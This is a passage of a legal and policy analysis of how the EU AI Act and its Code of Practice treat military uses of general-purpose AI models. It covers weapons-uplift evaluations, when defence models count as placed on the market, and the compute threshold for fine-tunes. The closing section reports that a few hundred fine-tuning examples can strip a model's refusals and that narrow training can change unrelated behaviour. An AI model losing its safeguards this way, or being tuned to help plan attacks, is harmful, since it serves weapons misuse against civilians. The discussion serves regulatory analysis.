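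By contrast, the developer of a model on general sale has duties under Chapter V before any army becomes a customer. If one defence contract ended those duties, every developer would have a simple way to avoid them. Even a court that accepted the governments' reading of Article 4(2) would have little reason to allow that. The same applies to a model supplied only to public bodies, if those bodies include police forces or gendarmeries doing police work.

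The argument also does not help a developer whose military customer is outside the EU. Article 4(2) and the opening sentence of Article 2(3) protect the competences of the Member States, so neither applies to a contract with the US armed forces.

The law is unclear when a developer adapts a commercial model for one Member State's armed forces. Following the reasoning in *B.K.*, a court could leave the developer's duties for the commercial model intact, including the duty to assess its risks. It could exempt the developer only from steps that would harm military operations, such as disclosing classified training data or restoring safeguards that the armed forces had asked it to remove.

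## Arguments for and against assessing conventional weapons under the Code

Even if a developer must still assess risks when an army buys its model, the Code's list of risks requires it to check whether the model helps with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but not whether it helps build a more accurate attack drone. Whether to extend the list is a policy question, and people disagree about it partly because they differ on how much current models add to work on conventional weapons and on who should supervise military technology.

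Researchers use "uplift" to mean the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it, using search engines, textbooks and other public tools.

### What critics of the present focus ask for

Most critics of the focus on CBRN weapons want measures other than a new entry in the Code. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that policymakers have worried about hypothetical CBRN weapons and neglected how armies already use AI, mainly to gather intelligence, watch people and pick targets. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker works at the messaging service Signal. They want governments to treat personal data in training sets as a security risk, because data used to target adverts can also help target weapons. They also want full records of the data and labour behind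 any military AI, and they suggest that armed forces may need models separate from commercial ones. They would not be satisfied with testing alone, because they know of no reliable way to stop personal data in a commercial model from contributing to targeting.

Their main examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, targeting systems that the Israeli military used in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of these is itself a general-purpose model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, citing the Israeli military's use of general-purpose models for target recommendations as part of a trend towards fielding under-tested AI. This is a concern about reliability, and an uplift test, which shows whether a model makes weapons more effective, would do little about a model that picks the wrong target.

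Peace and digital-rights organisations have focused on finished military systems. Tech Policy Press quotes Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX, who wants continuous monitoring because military AI keeps changing and may not meet EU standards when reused for civilian work. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi says checking a system when it enters the civilian market is too late. He wants prohibitions, safeguards and human rights protections for military AI itself. The academic paper *Taxonomy to Regulation* lists the exclusion of purely military systems as one of the Act's gaps.

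An article in TIME criticizes AI companies for focusing their safety work on a lone terrorist with a virus and giving less attention to states, terrorist groups and other weapons. Tests for pandemic risk are a poor substitute for testing for explosives risk, because making an improvised explosive involves different technical steps. Companies have publicly committed to covering CBRNe, where the "e" stands for explosives, but the Code's category covers only CBRN.

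Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, propose tests for military tasks, such as recognising targets in cluttered images or completing a mission while the enemy jams signals. Their proposal is for the United States, where a government standards body would design the tests. Under the Code, the provider tests its own model and reports to the AI Office.

When civil society groups contested the Code's list of risks, they argued for risks other than conventional weapons. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the Commission on the website of the Center for Democracy and Technology, objected that the third draft had made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and risks from sexual abuse imagery. Neither is among the four named risks in the final Code.

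### Models that already do some of the work

One argument for a conventional-weapons category is that armies and everyone else use much the same models. Khlaaf and colleagues describe how commercial developers adapt their general models for armed forces by training them further on military data. An armed group that cannot get such a version can still use the ordinary one. Another argument is that conventional weapons cause nearly all the violent deaths in current wars, so even modest help from a model could lead to many deaths.

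One counterargument is that the number of deaths a type of weapon causes does not show how many more a model would add. CBRN weapons are on the Code's list because a single successful attack could be catastrophic, whereas killing more people with artillery mostly requires more shells.

There is now some evidence that people have tried to use general-purpose AI models to develop conventional weapons. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists conventional weapons development among seven kinds of misuse that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. People tried to use its Claude models to develop software for firearms, missiles, armed drones and bombs. Three of the cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

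Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes tests of how well models find people and write weapons software. In one test, models had to work out where a photograph was taken. Mythos Preview did best, with a median error of 37 km. Elite players of the geography game GeoGuessr have a median error of about 151 km, but the comparison is rough because they play with different images. In another test, models had to work out which fictional social media accounts belonged to the same person. Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes on a set of posts that an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read.

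In the weapons tests, the models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle and had a limited number of trial flights to improve it. When the vehicle was parked and brightly coloured, software by Anthropic's Opus 5 hit it in 80% of launches. Software by Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit it in 15%, and software by Sonnet 5, a weaker Anthropic model, in 5%. Across all nine settings, Opus 5's rate fell to 20%, because no model's software could reliably hit vehicles that were camouflaged, evading the drone or surrounded by decoys.

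These results show ability in a simulation. Anthropic did not measure uplift directly or test any hardware. It regards the scores as a minimum because the models worked without the internet or a human partner. That seems reasonable, although the simulated camera images were much simpler than real ones. Anthropic competes with the makers of downloadable models, so its warnings about those models call for some caution.

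### Weapons work and ordinary engineering

Opponents of a new category can argue that these tests mostly measure engineering skill, which is what civilian customers pay for. Software that keeps a drone locked on to a moving car is as useful to a film crew as to an army. Anthropic expects the filters it built to block requests for weapons work to be imperfect because of this overlap.

Some military work does not look technical. Anthropic banned a China-based user who claimed to be a defence intelligence writer and had used Claude to compile a 23-page report for senior officials on microwave weapons deployed by a foreign military. The report was part of a project that relied on public information, and a journalist or a student of defence policy might ask for something very similar.

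However, CBRN weapons are harder to separate from ordinary knowledge than this argument assumes. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) examined whether a model helps non-experts plan CBRN attacks more than public tools alone. Specialists sometimes rated the instructions in model-assisted plans as highly as an expert's, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Dual use creates the same difficulty in biology. Anthropic's filters let through a request for help with a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, because the research aimed to weaken a virus, although the same findings could help someone make one more dangerous. Signatories must assess CBRN risks despite these problems, so blurred boundaries alone are a weak reason to leave out conventional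 weapons.

The objection is stronger for reducing the risk than for assessing it. A developer can refuse to help make viruses more dangerous and lose few customers, but it cannot withhold control engineering or image recognition without ruining the model for carmakers and robotics firms. Conventional uplift may therefore be feasible to assess but much harder to mitigate, and the Code expects providers to do both.

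The value of a model's help also depends on what else the user lacks. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a project's requirements to the rungs of a ladder. A model can explain how to enrich uranium but cannot supply centrifuges. Small drones are different because shops sell the hardware, and fighters already convert consumer quadcopters to drop grenades. For a small drone workshop, the missing rung may be a good programmer, whom a model can partly replace. A group that wants guided missiles still needs motors, explosives and a factory. A category that treated all conventional weapons alike would therefore be too crude.

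### Whether the most capable models are the right ones to test

Gupta and Reddie think governments are focusing on the wrong AI systems, because the ones that matter most militarily are small and specialised, not large language models. They argue that rules based on training compute miss these small systems. The Ukrainian military runs networks with a few million parameters on modest chips, and the smallest language models are roughly a thousand times larger. Gupta and Reddie are criticising US policy, but a new category in the Code would miss these systems too, because a network that only recognises targets is not a general-purpose model.

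A large model can, however, write the software for a small system. In the drone tests, the language model, rather than an engineer, wrote the code that the drone flew on. Testing large models would therefore cover one route to specialised weapons, but not the many routes that need no language model.

The results also bear on whether the risk is specific to the most capable models, as the Act's definition of systemic risk requires. The gap between these and other models was wide for drone software but sometimes narrow for finding people. When models estimated where Twitter users lived from a week of their posts, the median error was 20 km for Mythos Preview and 26 km for Kimi K3. Anthropic concludes that the underlying skills are now common across models. This weakens the case for making only the largest developers assess targeting help, because a user they turn away could get nearly the same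 help elsewhere.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the civil society group CDT, objected that the drafters had limited assessment to risks that arise strictly from high-impact capabilities, which left out risks to fundamental rights. If the drafters applied the same standard to conventional weapons, they could include weapons engineering more easily than surveillance and targeting, the uses that worry Khlaaf and colleagues most.

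Mythos 5 was much better than Opus 5 at working out where photographs were taken, but Opus 5 was better at steering drones. This supports the case for a new category, because a developer cannot reliably infer its model's performance in one field from its performance in the other, and so has to test both.

### Weapons law and export control

Opponents of including conventional weapons in the Code can point to existing rules. Under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a state that acquires a new weapon must check whether international law would prohibit its use. Gupta and Reddie consider this a better basis for regulating military AI than compute thresholds, because it is based on a weapon's effects. Governments also discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to the 2026 yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace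 research institute, they have paid more attention to military AI in general since 2023, at the United Nations and at summits on its responsible use. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Tech Policy Press that procurement, certification and operational standards for defence systems are "de facto mandatory".

All of these rules and talks concern armed forces and the weapons they acquire. A ministry's review of the drones it buys does not cover a drone that an armed group builds with help from a chatbot. Export controls come closer to covering this case, since exporters need a licence to send listed goods, software and technology out of the EU. But these controls govern where something goes and do not require a developer to find out what its model can do. Khlaaf and colleagues describe a similar gap in the United States, where restrictions on exporting bulk personal data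 did not extend to models trained on such data.

A non-proliferation paper on SIPRI's website (2025) argues more generally that dual-use AI blurs the boundaries between areas of regulation, and it questions whether existing rules are sufficient. The best argument for using the Code is probably that no other EU law appears to require developers to test whether general-purpose models can help with conventional weapons.

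### Testing effort and rearmament

Assessing conventional weapons would add to a Code that industry already considers too demanding. The trade association CCIA said in July 2025 that the final version "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers" (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice*, 2025). Each added risk takes specialists' time to assess, and a company that assigns more people to drones may assign fewer to pathogens. A convincing uplift study also takes a lot of work. Gupta and colleagues recommend that researchers fix their criteria in advance, define what public tools already offer and separate early warning signs from confirmed findings.

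That last recommendation suggests a cheaper approach, in which a provider could start with simulations like Anthropic's and run a study with human participants only if the results were worrying. Anthropic built its tests though nothing in the Code required it to, so at least one large developer can afford them. Only the few companies whose models carry systemic risk would have to build similar tests.

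Europe's rearmament makes governments wary of new burdens on suppliers. Kubilius, the defence commissioner, said in January 2026 that Europe was "radically increasing defense investments", according to Tech Policy Press. Neither he nor Gambula was discussing the Code, and CCIA's complaint was about the Code as a whole. Still, a defence ministry might object to a new category for conventional weapons because its supplier would have to tell an EU office how well the model helps to design weapons, and that ability may be why the ministry is buying the model.

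The Code's treatment of cyber offence partly answers this objection. Armed forces buy tools for cyber offence too, but the Code still requires every signatory to assess that capability. Assessing a capability does not stop a company from selling it to a government. The drafters could also limit a conventional-weapons category to help for people with no legal authority to make or use the weapons, which would leave contracts with EU armed forces largely unaffected.

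### Who should decide

A controlled study could settle part of the dispute by comparing engineers who use a model with engineers who use only public tools, on a harmless task that needs skills similar to those used in weapons work. If the model made little difference, the case for a new category would be much weaker. If leading models helped a lot and other models did not, the claim that weapons work cannot be distinguished from ordinary engineering would matter less.

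Research cannot determine who should act on an assessment's results. A Ukrainian drone manufacturer and an armed group may ask a model for the same code, and the developer currently decides which request is misuse. Its view may differ from a European government's. Anthropic, an American company, singles out China's army and security service as dangerous users and wants democracies to keep their lead in advanced chips. Gambula argues that constitutional and sovereignty constraints prevent the EU from centralising oversight of military AI as the United States does, and that Member States must have the final say. His argument concerns EU-funded projects, and it is weaker for a test that a private company runs on a product it sells to everyone.

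Gupta and Reddie want the testers to be independent of the companies, and they want researchers and civil society to have a say alongside governments and industry. They also warn that such tests can entrench a state's idea of security and draw attention away from harm to civilians. Ajanovic mainly calls for limits on how armies may use AI, which the Code cannot impose because only developers take on commitments under it.

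## When a model supplied to armed forces counts as placed on the EU market

The question of which risks to assess arises only for models that Chapter V covers. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the Guidelines, the duties depend on whether the model is general-purpose and whether the company is the provider that places it on the EU market. Some military models are too narrow to count as general-purpose. Others may never be placed on the market because a ministry builds them for itself or orders them for its sole use.

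The 2026 reform did not change either test. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the changes, lists no change to the definition of a general-purpose model or of placing on the market. The firm gives 2026 dates for the Guidelines, but the European Commission's own page dates them to July 2025.

### Why narrow models fall outside

Under the Commission's criterion, a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language or pictures. The Commission gives most weight to language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Computer code counts as text.

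Nearly all of the Commission's examples of narrow models used 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute threshold. Models for chess, weather or physical systems do not meet the criterion because they generate no language or pictures. Other examples do meet it, such as models that read text aloud, sharpen images, fill in missing parts of images or compose songs with lyrics. The Commission still excludes them if they can only do a narrow set of tasks well.

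A vision model trained only to find vehicles in drone footage is not a general-purpose AI model. It marks and labels objects in images but generates neither language nor pictures, and it performs a single task. More compute would not change this, and neither would a more dangerous use, such as picking out tanks for an attack drone.

The answer can change if the developer starts from a broad model. Suppose a company takes a large model that can describe and discuss pictures, then trains it on aerial images until it spots vehicles well. The European Commission noted, in questions and answers published before the Guidelines, that a model tuned for one task may still be general-purpose. If this model can still write reports and answer questions on other subjects, it is probably general-purpose. When a different company does the extra training, separate rules on modified models apply.

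A model that is broad within one field is harder to classify. An example would be a model with several billion parameters that learned from satellite images by filling in hidden parts of them, and that customers adapt to count ships, map floods or find missile launchers. Recital 98 suggests that it is general-purpose, because models with at least a billion parameters that learn from a large amount of data by "self-supervision" (without human labels) should count as displaying significant generality. The criterion in the Guidelines suggests the opposite, because the model does not generate language. The Commission allows for exceptions but gives no example of a model that qualifies through breadth within one field.

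### The protein model ESM3

The same conflict has come up in biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that helps researchers design new proteins. Given part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, ESM3 predicts the rest. The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train and is free to download for research. The larger versions, with 7 and 98 billion parameters, are available only through the developer's API, which filters requests for safety.

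Qureshi and colleagues compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step chain that runs from the intention to carry out a biological attack to the release of the agent. They estimated that the model could make four steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building it and turning it into a weapon. They based these estimates on the model's documentation rather than experiments, and they cite researchers who doubt that current biological tools add much to the real-world risk.

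They nevertheless conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 meaningfully. The model exceeds the compute threshold tenfold, but it does not generate human language, and it resembles the model for physical systems that the Commission gives as an example of an excluded model. Designating ESM3 as having systemic risk would not solve the problem, since Article 51 covers only models that are already general-purpose. This is odd because Annex XIII, which sets out the criteria for designation, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

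Qureshi and colleagues suggest that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and then designate ESM3. They also suggest that it revise the Guidelines, which it could do without new legislation, for instance to count a model as general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks within a specialised field. Another option is to amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.

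A test of breadth within a field would probably also cover the satellite model, but not the vehicle finder, which does only one thing. Covering the vehicle finder would require an amendment, and the argument for one is weaker than in biology. The legislators mentioned CBRN risks in recital 110 and biological sequences in Annex XIII, but gave no comparable sign that they were considering image recognition for weapons.

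### What counts as supplying a model

A model does not have to be available to the public to be on the market. In the Guidelines, the Commission gives examples of what a developer can do, for the first time in the EU, to place a model there:

- offer it through an API or a cloud service;
- upload it to a public repository for download, or distribute it in a software library;
- supply a physical copy, or copy the model onto a customer's own infrastructure;
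- build it into a chatbot or mobile app that people in the EU can use;
- use it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

Armed forces could obtain a model through a cloud service or, if their network has no internet connection, as a copy on their own servers. The list sets no minimum number of customers and makes no exception for secret contracts.

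The Commission wants these examples read together with its Blue Guide, a 2022 notice on how EU product rules work. The Blue Guide is not binding either, and it mostly concerns physical goods such as toys, lifts and machinery, but it covers supply in much more detail. Under the guide, supply requires an offer or agreement between at least two people or organisations to transfer ownership, possession or some other right over a finished product. A sale, loan, lease or gift is enough, even without a physical handover. A manufacturer's first supply to an end-user always counts as placing on the market, and a single custom-made unit counts the same as one from a long production run.

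Some exceptions in the Blue Guide matter for defence. A product made for the maker's own use is not on the market, unless the law in question covers own use. Nor is a product made in the EU for export, so a European company that trains a model solely for an army outside the EU has not placed it on the EU market. Handing over an unfinished product for testing does not count as placing it on the market either. An army could therefore try out a prototype before the duties start, but this exception would not help a developer whose finished model is already on sale.

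The date of supply also affects the deadline for compliance. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Blue Guide, ordering a product that does not exist yet does not place it on the market. If a ministry ordered a model in spring 2025 that had not yet been built, and the contractor delivered it in 2026, the model was placed on the market in 2026 at the earliest. The contractor would therefore not get the August 2027 deadline.

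The Blue Guide treats every unit as a separate product, so each copy of an old model would be new to the market when a ministry received it. This approach does not suit models well, and the Commission's Guidelines instead treat a model as the same model throughout its life. A developer that started selling a model in the EU in 2024 and installs a copy for a ministry in 2026 therefore probably still has until August 2027 to comply.

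### Developers that want to stay out of the EU

A developer based outside the EU can become a provider without dealing with anyone in Europe. If it supplies a model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds the model into an AI system and sells the system in the EU, the Commission considers the model to be on the EU market too, with the developer as its provider. But if the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use in systems intended for the EU, the company that built the system becomes the provider of the model.

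Suppose an American developer licenses a model to an American arms maker, which uses it in a planning tool and sells the tool to a Member State's army. If the licence doesn't mention the EU, the developer has the duties of a model provider, but if it clearly excludes the EU, the arms maker has them. The arms maker would then have to document how the developer trained the model, and the developer might have little interest in helping.

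It is unclear whether this rule applies when the system is exclusively military. The duties would start with the sale of a planning tool that the Act excludes, and the developer could argue that an excluded system cannot trigger them. This argument is not very strong, because Article 2(3) refers to the excluded systems as being placed on the market. The Commission also says the rule is meant to ensure that all general-purpose models used in the EU comply with the Act. But the rule comes from non-binding Guidelines, and the Commission gives no military example.

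The rule applies when the company or body that built the system puts it into service in the EU. Taken literally, it could also cover foreign forces, such as an American unit that builds a tool on an American model and starts using it at a base in Germany. The Commission probably did not have this case in mind. The model's developer can avoid the question by excluding the EU in its contract with the unit.

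### Six cases

The table shows how both tests apply to six hypothetical cases. Each case involves a broad language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. The results leave out the dispute about whether the military exclusion covers models.

| Case | Is the model on the EU market? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company sells a model to businesses in the EU and also licenses it to a defence ministry | Yes | The sale to businesses is enough, and the licence to the ministry does not undo it. |
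| A company copies its model onto a ministry's classified network | Almost certainly | The Commission's examples include copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure. |
| A contractor trains a model from scratch for one ministry | Uncertain, but more likely yes if the contractor delivers its own finished product | One customer can be enough, but the model may count as one that the ministry made for its own use. |
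| A ministry trains a model for itself | Probably not | The ministry supplies it to no one. Some uses that affect people's rights might change this. |
| A foreign developer makes a version for its own government and never offers it in the EU | No, if it sells no other version there | Nobody supplies the model in the EU. If another version is on sale there, it is uncertain how far the duties extend to the government version. |
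| An arms maker in the EU builds a product on open weights | Yes, normally with the original developer as provider | The developer placed the model on the market by publishing it for download in the EU. |

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's life. A commercial version sold in the EU and a version with fewer safeguards supplied to a foreign government may therefore be one model, and the duty to assess risks throughout the model's life, read literally, would cover both. However, systemic risk concerns effects on the EU market, and a version that runs only on the foreign government's network may have few. A developer could reasonably assess the possibility that the government version leaks and leave out the foreign government's own operations.

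If a foreign headquarters uses the model to produce reports and sends them to an EU army, this does not place the model on the EU market. The Act covers some foreign AI systems because people use their output in the EU, but it has no such rule for models.

A ministry that trains its own model can invoke the Blue Guide's own-use exception. The Act covers own use of AI systems, but not of models. A ministry and its army are also usually part of the same legal person, the state, so passing the model between them is not a supply.

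Under the Commission's example of internal use, a ministry could place its model on the market by using it to vet recruits or decide on soldiers' pensions, because these uses affect the rights of people in the EU. But a court might not follow the Commission, because Article 3(10) requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity" and deciding on pensions is not commercial. The ministry's argument that its model is not on the market would be weaker if it licensed the model to arms companies for a fee.

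An arms maker that uses an open-weight model normally has no duties as a model provider unless it changes the model substantially. The original developer can use the open-source exemption if the model has no systemic risk, and it may be able to keep the exemption while banning use in weapons. The Commission accepts licence terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not discriminate.

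A foreign developer that publishes weights online might argue that it did not target the EU, since under the Blue Guide a website does not do so merely because people there can open it. But delivery to the EU is strong evidence of supply, and a download there delivers the model immediately. A developer that wants to avoid the EU market would be safer excluding the EU in its licence, although the licence would then no longer be free and open-source as the Commission defines it.

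### A model built for one ministry

The hardest case is a large language model that a ministry pays a company to train on military documents and that no one else will ever use. The Blue Guide supports treating delivery of the model as placing it on the market, since the first supply to an end-user always counts, whether the manufacturer makes one unit or many. In the Guidelines, the Commission similarly treats a model as placed on the market when its developer first makes it available to a downstream company or body in the EU.

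The opposing argument is that the ministry is making the model, with the company's help. The Act's definition of a provider includes a body that has a model developed and places it on the market under its own name. In the Commission's example, if A has B develop a model and A then places it on the market, A is the provider. Here the ministry is A, and because it keeps the model to itself, the own-use exception would apply as if its own staff had developed it.

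Much depends on the contract. If the company trains the model on its own computers, owns it until delivery and supplies it under its own name, the company looks like a seller with one customer. If the ministry owns the data and the weights from the start and the company's engineers work under the ministry's direction, the company looks more like hired staff. In that case, the company may never transfer a finished product, which the Blue Guide requires for placing on the market. Many contracts will fall in between, for example if the ministry owns the weights but the company may reuse its training methods for other customers.

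The company could also argue that a model confined to one state's network does not meet Article 3(10)'s requirement that it be for use "on the Union market". That argument would also apply to a commercial model whose first EU customer is a ministry with a classified network, and it conflicts with the Commission's example of placing a model on the market by copying it onto a customer's own infrastructure.

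The Commission could remove much of the doubt by adding an example about public contracts when it next updates the Guidelines. Until then, a ministry can reduce the doubt by owning and controlling the model from the start. It has reason to do so because a contractor that counts as the provider must publish a summary of the model's training content.

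## Defence fine-tunes and the one-third compute rule

Few ministries will train a language model from scratch when they can fine-tune an existing one by training it further on military documents. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters so that it learns the vocabulary of a field, answers in a particular format or stops refusing certain requests. The legislators accepted in recital 97 that fine-tuning can turn a model into a new one, but they did not specify when this happens or who is then responsible. Under the European Commission's Guidelines, the answer depends on who does the tuning and, if that is not the original developer, on how much the tuning changes the model.

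### Developers, customers and API access

The Commission treats all of a developer's later training as part of the same model's life, so a version that the developer or its subcontractor trains for an army is not a new model, however much compute the training takes. The developer's existing duties extend to the army's version, so the developer must update the model's documentation, apply its copyright policy to the new training data and, if the model has systemic risk, assess and mitigate the risks of that version.

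The glossary of the safety chapter in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* follows the same approach. One model can have many versions, including some "fine-tuned for different purposes" and some with different safeguards. When signatories assess a risk, they must consider all the versions that together create it, including the most advanced versions, copies of them with few or no safeguards, and versions in wide use. An army's version of a leading model with most of its refusals removed would therefore be part of this assessment even if only a few hundred people used it. Signatories must also describe the versions in their reports to the AI Office and explain how their safeguards and risks differ.

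Treating all versions as one model can also help the developer. If it trains a defence version in late 2026 from a model that was on the market before August 2025, the new version appears to share the older model's later deadline of August 2027.

A downstream modifier is anyone who changes a model without being its original provider or acting for that provider. This includes a ministry or arms maker that holds a copy of the weights and tunes them for its own purposes. If a ministry hires a contractor to tune weights that the ministry controls, the ministry is probably the modifier. The Commission gives no example of this, but it takes the same approach when one body has another develop a new model. A contractor that tunes an open model and sells the result as its own product would itself be the modifier.

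Tuning through an API is harder to classify. The customer uploads training examples, and the developer uses its own computers to train a private version of the model, which the customer can use without holding the weights. In a footnote, the European Commission says that such cases need individual assessment and that control over the weights may be an important factor. By that measure, the developer is doing the tuning. But the customer chooses the data and the purpose, and if the data is classified, the developer may not be able to look at it.

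If the developer counts as the modifier, the ministry's private version is another version of the developer's model, and the developer has to account for changes it may not be able to examine. If the ministry is the modifier instead, it will almost certainly have no obligations under the rules, because hardly any fine-tune is large enough to make a modifier a provider.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

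A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Since this is hard to measure, the Commission uses an indicative criterion of whether the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

Developers often keep their compute figures secret. A modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's compute, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

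The Commission justifies the criterion by the purpose of each duty. A model modified this heavily probably behaves differently from the original, so companies that build on it and authorities need documentation. The modification probably also used a lot of data, which makes the copyright policy and the summary of training content relevant. If the original model has systemic risk, its developer could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change that risk, so the modifier should assess it.

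The threshold depends on the original model's compute because tuning a large model takes more compute than tuning a small one on the same documents. With a single fixed threshold, people modifying large models would become providers after using much less data than people modifying small ones. The Commission also did not want to discourage people from modifying small models.

Lawyers and the Commission's question-and-answer page differ on how firm the one-third criterion is. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, treats significant change as the core test and the one-third figure as a rule of thumb, which matches the Guidelines. The Commission's page says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one third. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*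 (2025), a post on a legal blog, criticises the lack of specificity about what makes a change significant, and modifiers have almost no other guidance than the compute figure.

### A worked example

For a large language model, the Commission suggests a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three quarters of an English word. The factor of six covers roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four to calculate how the parameters should change.

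A contractor that tuned a 120-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of military text (about 7 million pages) would use 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^9) = 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. If training the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and the contractor would have used less than a two-thousandth of that. To reach the threshold, it would need about 14 trillion tokens, or about 20 billion pages.

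The number of parameters is the same before and after tuning, so it cancels out of the comparison. For models like this one, a modifier in effect crosses the threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, counting every repeated pass. The contractor would have to go through its 5 billion tokens nearly 2,800 times to cross it.

The Commission also lets modifiers estimate compute from hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Using its figures for Nvidia's H100 chip, a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, 1,000 chips would finish the contractor's tuning in about two hours but would need nearly eight months to reach the threshold.

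The threshold is much lower if the contractor does not know the original compute and the model has no systemic risk:

| What the contractor knows about the original model | Threshold | Tokens needed to reach it with 120 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | About 14 trillion |
| It has systemic risk, but the compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | About 4.6 trillion |
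| It has no systemic risk, and the compute is unknown | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | About 46 billion |

A large defence contractor could plausibly gather 46 billion tokens, so it has good reason to ask the developer how much compute it used, or to estimate this from published details such as the number of training tokens. If the developer used 6 × 10^24 FLOP, for example, the threshold would rise to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, 60 times the fixed one. Estimates may be off by up to 30%.

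The simple formula works only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* from April 2025 used an earlier version of the formula, in which P was the number of parameters in use, which suits these models better. If a tenth of the parameters were in use, tuning on the same number of tokens would take a tenth of the compute. The ratio to the original training compute would stay the same, but reaching the fixed thresholds would take ten times as many tokens.

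Some compute counts even though it does not directly change the model. For models with systemic risk, the Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes. If a model writes 100 practice intelligence reports and engineers train on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Testing the finished model does not count, and neither does training a separate model that only scores answers.

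Engineers can merge two models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes very little computing. When the Commission adds up a model's total training compute, it includes the training of all the weights that went into it. If the same rule applied to modifications, a contractor that merged two equally large open models could exceed the one-third threshold without doing any training. The Guidelines do not settle whether the rule applies, or whether several rounds of tuning by the same contractor count together.

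### What a modifier above the threshold owes

A modifier whose compute exceeds the one-third threshold has limited duties if the original model has no systemic risk and the modified one stays below 10^25 FLOP in total. It must document its modification, have a copyright policy for the data it used and publish a summary of that data. It does not have to document the original model. A modifier based outside the EU also needs an authorised representative there.

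The modifier's duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission then presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must notify the Commission, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate, and must meet all the duties in Article 55.

It is not clear whether the modifier must assess the whole model or only its own changes. Under recital 109, a modifier's obligations should be limited to the modification. The Commission's Guidelines repeat this for ordinary models but not for models with systemic risk. On its question-and-answer page, the Commission limits obligations to documenting the modification, without mentioning systemic risk. Under the AI Office's April 2025 draft, by contrast, the modifier would have had to assess the systemic risks of the modified model anew,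 using whatever information about the original was available.

The draft's approach seems more sensible, because a modifier can hardly judge whether its version helps with cyberattacks by looking only at what it changed. But a contractor would be in a difficult position under this approach if the original developer refused to share its test results.

### What a small fine-tune can change

The main objection to the criterion is that compute is a weak measure of how much a modification matters. Safety researchers found in 2025 and 2026, as they had earlier, that a little further training, sometimes on only a few hundred examples, can remove much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Even harmless training data can weaken refusals by accident. They also found that training a model to do one narrow thing badly, such as writing insecure code, can change its behaviour on unrelated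 subjects.

Tuning the 120-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes 3.6 × 10^17 FLOP, or about 12 minutes on a single H100 chip. The threshold in the example is about 28 million times higher. A ministry that wants a model to discuss explosives or write attack plans without refusing might need little more tuning than this.

There is less evidence that light tuning adds dangerous knowledge. It seems mostly to bring out what the model learned in pre-training, so compute may be a better guide to new capabilities than to lost safeguards. Even for new capabilities, a threshold based on the original model's compute is awkward because it gives the most freedom to those who modify the most capable models. The more compute the developer used, the more a modifier can use before it becomes a provider.

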